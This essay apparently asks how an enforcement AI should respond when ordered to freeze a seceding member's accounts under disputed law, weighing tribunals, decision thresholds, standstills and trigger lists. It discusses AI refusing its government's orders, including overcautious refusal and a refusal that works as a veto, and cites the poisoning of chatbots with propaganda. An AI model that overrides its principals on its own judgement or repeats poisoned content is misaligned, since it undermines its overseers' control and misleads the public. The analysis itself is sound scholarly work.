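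Some participants at the Cambridge workshop suggested giving AIs fiduciary duties, which are duties to act in other people's interests, towards a wide group that might include the general public. In M's case, that group would presumably include M's residents, who are still part of U's public until the exit takes effect. The AI would then stop treating U's ministers as its only clients, but it would still have to weigh the residents' interests against everyone else's, with even less guidance than the law provides.

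Participants also worried that imposing legal duties on AIs would draw attention away from the companies that develop them. Letting the AI's own reading decide the matter could do the same for governments. If the freeze turned out to be unlawful, U's ministers could blame the software, and the developer could blame the ministers' instructions. A minister who had to sign a legal opinion, or a judge who had to publish one, would find it much harder to avoid responsibility.

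### An international court or an agreed tribunal

Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the law-following idea to agreements between states. Their treaty-following AI would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty the governments had designated. The treaty would act as a technical limit on the AI's actions, without giving the AI legal duties of its own. This could reassure other governments that the AI would keep to the agreement even when unmonitored.

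If U is an organisation of states, such an AI could interpret its founding treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention requires treaties to be read in good faith, giving their terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It does not specify who may interpret a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that an AI may do so to regulate its own conduct, though its reading would not bind anyone else.

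They then ask whether the AI should adopt the best reading, as a neutral judge would, or any defensible reading that favours its own government, as that government's lawyers often do. They doubt that states would deploy AIs that ignored their interests entirely, and they think treaty partners might tolerate small differences in interpretation. That may be true of a fishing quota, but in M's case one defensible reading favours U and allows the freeze, while another favours M and forbids it. AIs that each favoured their own side would therefore reproduce the disagreement between the two courts.

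Even an impartial AI could have unreliable evidence. The Vienna Convention also requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied the treaty since they made it, and governments could plant false or misleading records of this practice online. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research on the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian propaganda articles a day, probably to influence language models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaty-following AIs could rely only on authenticated records of how states had applied the treaty. That would keep out forgeries, but M and U would still have to agree on who authenticates the records.

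A tribunal that both sides accepted beforehand would remove most of these problems. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could create one, and that the tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before any real dispute arose. U's members could have asked it, for example, whether a 54% vote on a 61% turnout would be enough. Montenegro and Serbia gained a similar advantage by agreeing on their threshold in advance. Hart's worry about settling future cases before their facts are known still applies, but a tribunal can distinguish an earlier hypothetical if the real facts differ, whereas a fixed percentage applies regardless.

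This is the best of the six options, because M would have consented to the interpreter as well as to the rule. But a tribunal may gradually depart from what the member states intended, which could give them a reason to leave. Existing courts may resist losing authority to it. A government can also disable a tribunal by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. U's founding treaty could guard against this by letting an outside official fill any vacancy after a fixed time.

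The treaty would also have to give the tribunal power over any dispute about a member's exit, even after the date the member says it left. Otherwise M could announce that it had left the treaty and that the tribunal could no longer rule on whether it had left properly.

An existing international court is a poorer substitute. The International Court of Justice's opinion on Kosovo came more than two years after the declaration and left the right to secede undecided. Only states can be parties to its cases, so if U is a federal state, M could not sue unless it was already a state. If U is an organisation, M could not sue U itself. A UN body could request an advisory opinion, as the General Assembly did for Kosovo, but M and U could not count on that.

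M and U never agreed on a tribunal, and neither government has much reason to accept one now that its own court has ruled in its favour. An AI designed to follow only an agreed tribunal would therefore have no ruling to follow when the order to freeze M's accounts arrived.

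## What should the AI do while the law is unsettled?

U has ordered the AI to freeze M's accounts, but the AI still cannot tell whether M is leaving lawfully. If it freezes the accounts, it may coerce a member that was entitled to leave, and if it refuses, it may help an unlawful exit succeed. Judges face a similar choice when asked for an order that will apply until the trial, and their practice suggests a simple rule.

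### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that M's exit is lawful. Let W be the cost of coercing a member that is leaving lawfully, and R the cost of standing aside from one that is not. A freeze is a mistake only if the exit is lawful, so its expected cost is p × W. Refusing is a mistake only if the exit is unlawful, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × R. The freeze is the cheaper choice when

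p × W < (1 − p) × R

Adding p × R to both sides and dividing by R + W gives

p < R / (R + W)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, and the AI freezes the accounts whenever the exit is more likely to be unlawful than lawful. The threshold falls as wrongful coercion becomes more harmful. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means W = 10R, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 0.09.

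The AI also needs a value for p. Suppose it puts the probability that the exit is lawful at 0.05 on the reading of U's court, 0.9 on the reading of M's court and 0.5 on the reading of an outside panel of lawyers. It gives these readings weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so p is 0.025 + 0.18 + 0.15, or 0.355. If W = R, the threshold is 0.5, p is below it, and the AI freezes the accounts. If W = 9R, the threshold is 0.1, p is above it, and the AI refuses to freeze them. The decision changes when W reaches about 1.8 times R. Different weights can change it too.

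| Weights for U's court, M's court and the panel | p | W = R (threshold 0.5) | W = 2R (threshold 0.33) | W = 9R (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.355 | Freeze | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.61 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 0.095 | Freeze | Freeze | Freeze |

M and U would dispute the harms as much as the weights. M's residents would include unpaid wages and untreated patients in W. U's ministers would include in R the danger that other members will also leave. An accountant could estimate the wages, but nobody can measure the danger of further exits, which might be the largest term in the calculation.

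The panel is the only one of the three interpreters that belongs to neither side, but it has little influence. With the original weights and W = R, the AI freezes the accounts unless the panel is more than 98% sure that the exit is lawful. With W = 9R, the AI refuses to freeze them even if the panel is certain that the exit is unlawful, because M's own court adds 0.18 to p, which alone exceeds the threshold.

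The standing rule is also stricter than this formula, because it forbids the AI ever to coerce a member that is withdrawing lawfully. Read literally, the rule makes W infinite and the threshold zero, so the slightest doubt would protect any member, however weak its claim. Setting W equal to R goes too far the other way, since the AI would freeze M's accounts despite a more than one-in-three chance of breaking the rule. The drafters probably wanted a value of W between these two, but they didn't specify one.

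The formula also assumes a correct answer exists. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a law-following AI may encounter questions that are indeterminate, not just hard. Then p is not the probability of anything, and further research would not bring it closer to 0 or 1. The drafters would have to specify separately what the AI should do in such cases.

### What judges add to the formula

In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the American judge Richard Posner (1986) set out the same comparison for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that apply until a trial. A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, and the distributor wanted the contract to stay in force while it sued. Posner wrote that a judge should grant the injunction only if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp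 is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge agrees. If M were the plaintiff and asked a judge to stop the freeze, P would be p, Hp would be W and Hd would be R, so the judge would stop the freeze in exactly the cases where the AI would refuse to carry it out.

Posner counted only irreparable harm, which is harm that a later judgment could not compensate for. The distributor's losses were irreparable mainly because the insolvent manufacturer could not have paid damages. U could repay a week's interest on M's investment fund, so freezing the fund for a week adds little to W, but U could not make up for a week of missed dialysis. U might also suffer irreparable harm if M moved its reserves abroad and U could never recover them. The AI should therefore make the comparison separately for each kind of account.

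Harm to third parties also counts, including harm to M's patients and pensioners. The distributor also had to post a $5 million bond to compensate the manufacturer if the injunction turned out to be wrong. U could likewise deposit money before any freeze, to compensate M's residents if the freeze turned out to be wrong. Having to find that money might make ministers think harder about how confident they were.

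Posner did not offer the formula as a new legal standard, and he accepted that judges usually cannot quantify its terms. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will recorded the criticism that the formula virtually abolished judges' customary discretion. That criticism has more force when a machine decides, because a figure like 0.355 looks like a measurement but depends on weights somebody chose. The formula is better for exposing assumptions than for authorising a freeze. If the AI had to record its values for p, W and R, a court could at least see which of them decided the matter.

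### A standstill while a tribunal decides

The formula compares only two choices, but the AI might also be able to wait. If W and R are both 100 and p is still 0.355, the expected loss is 35.5 for an immediate freeze and 64.5 for an outright refusal. A standstill, in which neither side may change the facts while a tribunal decides, might cause the two sides a combined loss of 20. If the tribunal then made the wrong decision one time in ten, the total expected loss would be 30, less than for either alternative.

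International judges can order a standstill without deciding who is probably right. In October 2023 Venezuela announced a referendum on creating a Venezuelan state in the Essequibo region, which it claims and which makes up more than two-thirds of Guyana. Guyana asked the International Court of Justice for an interim order in its existing border case. The court's *Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899 (Guyana v. Venezuela)* (2023) sets out the tests for such an order: the court must appear to have jurisdiction, the right the applicant claims must be plausible, the order must be linked to that right, and there must be a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

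"Plausible" is a much lower standard than "probable". M's claim would very likely meet it, since M's apex court has accepted the claim, and U's very likely would too. An AI could therefore apply this test without giving a precise value for p.

Two days before the referendum, the judges unanimously ordered Venezuela not to change Guyana's administration and control of the territory, and ordered both countries not to aggravate the dispute. They did not stop the vote, although Guyana had asked them to. A similar order in M's case would let M campaign, vote and go to court, but not take over U's customs posts. U could argue that M's vote was void, but could not freeze the accounts.

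A standstill favours whoever is in control when it begins, which gives each side a reason to seize more just before it starts. The *Brioni Declaration* (*Joint Declaration*, 1991) dealt with this by returning some matters to their position at an earlier date. European Community ministers brokered it on 7 July 1991, after Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence from Yugoslavia on 25 June and fighting had broken out in Slovenia. Border security returned to the position before 25 June. Slovenian police controlled the border crossings but had to follow federal regulations. Slovenian officials collected the customs duties, which remained federal revenue. The money went into a joint account that the federal and Slovenian finance ministers controlled with outside help.

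The joint account is a promising model for an enforcement AI. If M and U disagreed about who was entitled to M's customs revenue, the AI could pay it into an account that neither side could empty alone. The AI would not have to judge whether the exit was lawful.

Slovenia and Croatia agreed to suspend further steps towards independence for three months. Outside monitors were to check this suspension, according to PA-X's *Memorandum of Understanding on the Monitor Mission to Yugoslavia*. The Slovenia Times reports that some Slovenes saw the deal as a temporary renunciation of independence, but on 18 July the Yugoslav leadership decided to withdraw its troops from Slovenia. Milan Kucan (1991), in *May the 15th Day of War Be the First Day of Peace*, told the Slovenian assembly that the declaration had gained "three months of still uncertain peace".

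Croatia fared much worse. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported ten hours of fierce fighting between Serbs and Croats on the day the leaders accepted the plan, and the war there grew over the following months. Croatia had a large Serb minority, many of whom did not want to leave Yugoslavia, whereas Slovenia had no comparable group. The declaration described the protection of minorities as critical to the success of the talks, but it provided for only 30 to 50 unarmed observers. A standstill between governments does little to protect people from their neighbours or the local police.

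### Stalling and manufactured doubt

U has a reason to prolong a standstill, because M remains a member while it lasts. Delay can also make a standstill worse than an immediate freeze. If the standstill in the example caused a loss of 40 instead of 20, its total expected loss would be 50, and a freeze would again look like the choice with the lowest expected loss.

The dispute between Guyana and Venezuela shows how long a case can last. Guyana filed its case at the International Court of Justice in March 2018, and Venezuela at first refused to take part. Hearings ended on 11 May 2026, and the Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reported that the final ruling was expected early in the new year. *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (Silva, 2026) reported that Venezuela's acting president said in November that the country would not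 accept the court's role.

An arbitration over Abyei, an oil-rich area between northern and southern Sudan, went much faster. Sudan's government had rejected an expert commission's report on the area's boundaries. In July 2008 the government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, the former southern rebels, agreed to let a tribunal decide whether the experts had exceeded their mandate. They used arbitration rules for disputes in which only one party is a state, so the southern side could take part without being a state. M could use similar rules even if U were a federal state.

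The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *GOS-SPLM Terms of Appointment* (2008) made the court's secretary-general the appointing authority. Each side chose two arbitrators in August, and the court appointed the fifth on 27 October, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Boundary Demarcation*. The court's *Final Award* (2009) followed on 22 July, just over a year after the agreement. Despite the quick ruling, Sudan's army seized Abyei's main town in May 2011.

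U's founding text could set similar deadlines and attach a consequence to each. If U failed to appoint an arbitrator or file its arguments on time, the AI would refuse to freeze M's accounts until the tribunal ruled. If M missed a deadline, it would lose the protection of the standstill. The AI could tell whether a deadline had been missed by checking the date. The founding text should also protect the AI's power to refer the question. Otherwise, the legislature could remove that power by ordinary statute, as Alberta's legislature did with its chief electoral officer's power of referral.

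Lithuania found another defence against stalling in 1990. Its parliament agreed to freeze its declaration of independence for 100 days in return for talks with Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Last of Kremlin's Sanctions Lifted, Lithuania Says* reported that the 100 days would start only when the talks did, so Moscow could not use them up by delaying. Only Lithuania could extend or end the freeze, according to Time. But these terms could not restrain Soviet troops. ENRS's *Declaration of independence by Lithuania in 1990* recounts that they attacked in Vilnius in January 1991 and 14 civilians died.

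Members can abuse a standstill too. If a plausible claim is enough to trigger one, a member that wants to avoid a tax or a debt might hold a quick referendum, obtain a ruling from its own court and demand protection. Requiring a higher probability would discourage this but bring back the disputes about weights. A better solution would be to make false claims unprofitable by requiring the member to keep paying its taxes and debts, if necessary into a joint account, and giving it no new powers during the standstill. An outside tribunal could also reject hopeless claims early. In Guyana's case, judges took only 32 days to decide on the interim order.

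Even 32 days is slow for software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the law must apply to AI agents at the time of each act and as fast as they act. This matters most for M's reserves, which M could move abroad within minutes. If both sides had accepted a standstill, the AI could let through ordinary payments, up to the previous year's monthly average, and hold larger ones until both sides approved them. Without M's agreement, the hold would be coercion, though mild and mostly reversible.

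### A list of agreed triggers

U's members could reduce the need for legal judgement by agreeing on what a member must do to leave. For example, the AI would treat M as lawfully withdrawing once it had confirmed the following:

- M's parliament has given written notice.
- An outside electoral body has certified that at least 55% of voters chose to leave.
- Ninety days have passed since the notice.
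- No agreed tribunal has suspended the process.

M would not yet qualify, because it has given no notice and only 54% of its voters chose to leave. Its government could argue that the threshold is unwise, but legal commentaries and judgments from friendly courts would not change the result. A trigger list therefore protects well against manufactured doubt.

The AI would still have to notice when information was missing, which current systems often fail to do. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading AI platforms on claims for unemployment benefit in Colorado. Each platform had the relevant law and the state's official guidance, but some cases lacked necessary facts. In those cases, the platforms should have said that the claim could not be decided yet. They did so only 15% of the time on average, and otherwise usually issued a decision. More elaborate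 prompts reduced this error but also made the platforms withhold decisions in clear cases.

A checklist worked much better, raising overall accuracy to 89%. The researchers had the AI list every legal requirement, compare each one with the facts, and decide only if nothing was missing. An enforcement AI could check U's triggers the same way and report, for instance, that it had no certificate from the electoral body. But the study dealt with missing facts, not unclear law. If a trigger required "a majority of M's people", the AI could have every relevant fact and still not know which majority counted.

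Wrong decisions at this scale can do great harm. Afane and colleagues recount that Michigan's automated benefits system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud, and that many had wages garnished or tax refunds seized before the errors were discovered. Mistakenly freezing M's accounts could affect the whole population within a day.

A fixed list can also produce a bad result in a case its drafters did not foresee. M might satisfy every condition even though soldiers had frightened its opponents away from the polls. Allowing the electoral body to refuse a certificate would help but bring back some human judgement. A list also won't protect minorities unless its drafters include protections for them. They could add a trigger, such as a treaty guaranteeing minority rights, but U might then block the exit by refusing to sign it. An outside body would have to certify the guarantees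 instead.

None of this can help M now, because M and U never agreed on a list. If the AI invented one, it would be choosing the law for them.

### Limits on means

Some measures a state might take are unlawful whether or not the secession is lawful. Human rights law protects M's residents even where the UN Charter's ban on force does not. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may suspend some rights in a public emergency, but not the right to life or the ban on torture. In 1990, a UN congress adopted principles on police use of force, under which officers who disperse an unlawful but peaceful assembly should avoid force or, if they cannot, use as little as necessary. These principles are not binding in themselves, but they suit a disputed referendum because an officer can follow them without knowing whether the vote is lawful.

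If the dispute becomes an armed conflict, Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions forbids both sides from murdering or torturing people who are not fighting, or taking them hostage. Under the same article, applying these rules does not affect the parties' legal status, so U could obey them without conceding that M was a state. A 1977 protocol, which binds the states that have ratified it, bans collective punishment and the starvation of civilians as a method of combat. It also preserves a government's responsibility to defend national unity "by all legitimate means".

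These rules barely cover bank accounts. The two UN human rights covenants provide that no people may be deprived of its own means of subsistence, but M and U would disagree about whether M's residents are a "people". A more practical model is a Security Council resolution of December 2022, which exempted humanitarian aid and support for basic human needs from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. The resolution does not govern a freeze inside a union, but U's drafters could copy its exemption.

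For example, they could forbid the AI to block wages, pensions, or payments for food, water and medical care. They could also limit any permitted freeze to named accounts and end it after 30 days unless a judge renewed it. Lithuania's experience shows why broad economic measures need such limits. In April 1990 Gorbachev cut off Lithuania's oil and most of its gas, and about 50,000 of its 1.1 million workers lost their jobs because of the shortages, according to the Los Angeles Times.

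These limits do not depend on p, so M cannot weaken or extend them by manufacturing doubt. Nor can U escape them by stalling a tribunal. The limits also protect people in M who voted to stay, who would lose their wages along with everyone else in a general freeze.

The limits do not protect M's exit, however, and could even make U's coercion easier to justify. Suppose freezing only M's reserves would cause M a loss of just half of R if its exit were lawful. The threshold would rise to 0.67, and the AI would freeze the reserves even with p at 0.61. This calculation overstates the case for a mild measure because such a measure would also do less to stop an unlawful exit. But U could keep adding mild measures until M could not function, so the AI would have to assess their combined effect.

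### Refusing to coerce without helping

The AI could also decline to freeze the accounts while doing nothing new for M. It would keep paying salaries and pensions. It would not transfer U's property to M, accept M's new passports, warn M about U's plans, or obstruct human officials who acted on their own authority. The governor of Southern Rhodesia gave civil servants much the same instruction in 1965.

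U can object that this takes M's side. The salaries the AI keeps paying include those of M's police, who may soon occupy the customs posts, and every week of normal service helps M's government establish itself. If nobody else can freeze the accounts, the AI's refusal amounts to a veto over an elected government.

This is largely true, and it would be misleading to call the refusal neutral. But a freeze takes U's side at least as plainly, so the drafters have to judge which mistakes would be easier to correct. If a tribunal later rules for U, it can usually still freeze an account, but a hospital whose account was wrongly frozen cannot go back and treat the patients it missed. M's reserves are an exception, so there is good reason to treat them separately.

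U could avoid the veto by keeping a slower process in which a judge signs an order and human bank staff carry it out. The AI's refusal would then cause U some delay and require named people to take responsibility. Those people could still refuse an illegal order, but the process works only if U still employs people who can do the job.

An AI can also be too cautious. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues gives the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it, though few account freezes are that urgent. Obedience has dangers too, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems that never contest entrenched interpretations of law could create even harder problems.

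The most serious objection is that a rule against coercing M could leave people inside M without U's protection. Suppose M's police begin driving a minority from its villages. The standing rule protects M from coercion over its withdrawal, and stopping a police officer from burning a house is not a response to that withdrawal. U's AI could therefore still direct police to the village, keep an escape route open and freeze the accounts of the people organising the attacks.

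U might use this exception as a pretext, much as Russia used claims about ethnic Russians in Ukraine. The AI should therefore require evidence of specific attacks, from outside monitors where they have access, and end its measures when the danger ends. In an emergency, it may have to act before monitors arrive. If it turns out to be wrong, sending police to one village would be easier to correct than freezing all of M's accounts.
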